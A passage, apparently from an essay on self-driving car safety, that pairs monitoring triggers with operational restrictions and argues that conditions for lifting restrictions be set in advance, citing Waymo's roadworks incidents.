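| The sequential test for late detections reaches its threshold | Stops driving after dark on streets with parked vans |
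| One serious collision with a pedestrian who stepped out | Restricts those streets and reopens the safety case |

The top row doesn't need a statistical test. According to the proof, such an event can never happen, so a single one shows that the proof, the code or an assumption is wrong.

The company should also set the conditions for lifting a restriction in advance. Waymo's April measures concentrated on known closures, and its cars entered roadworks again in May, partly because of a wrong choice between hazards. A stricter condition would have required the cars to pass tests with unannounced closures, including some with another hazard nearby, before returning to the motorway.
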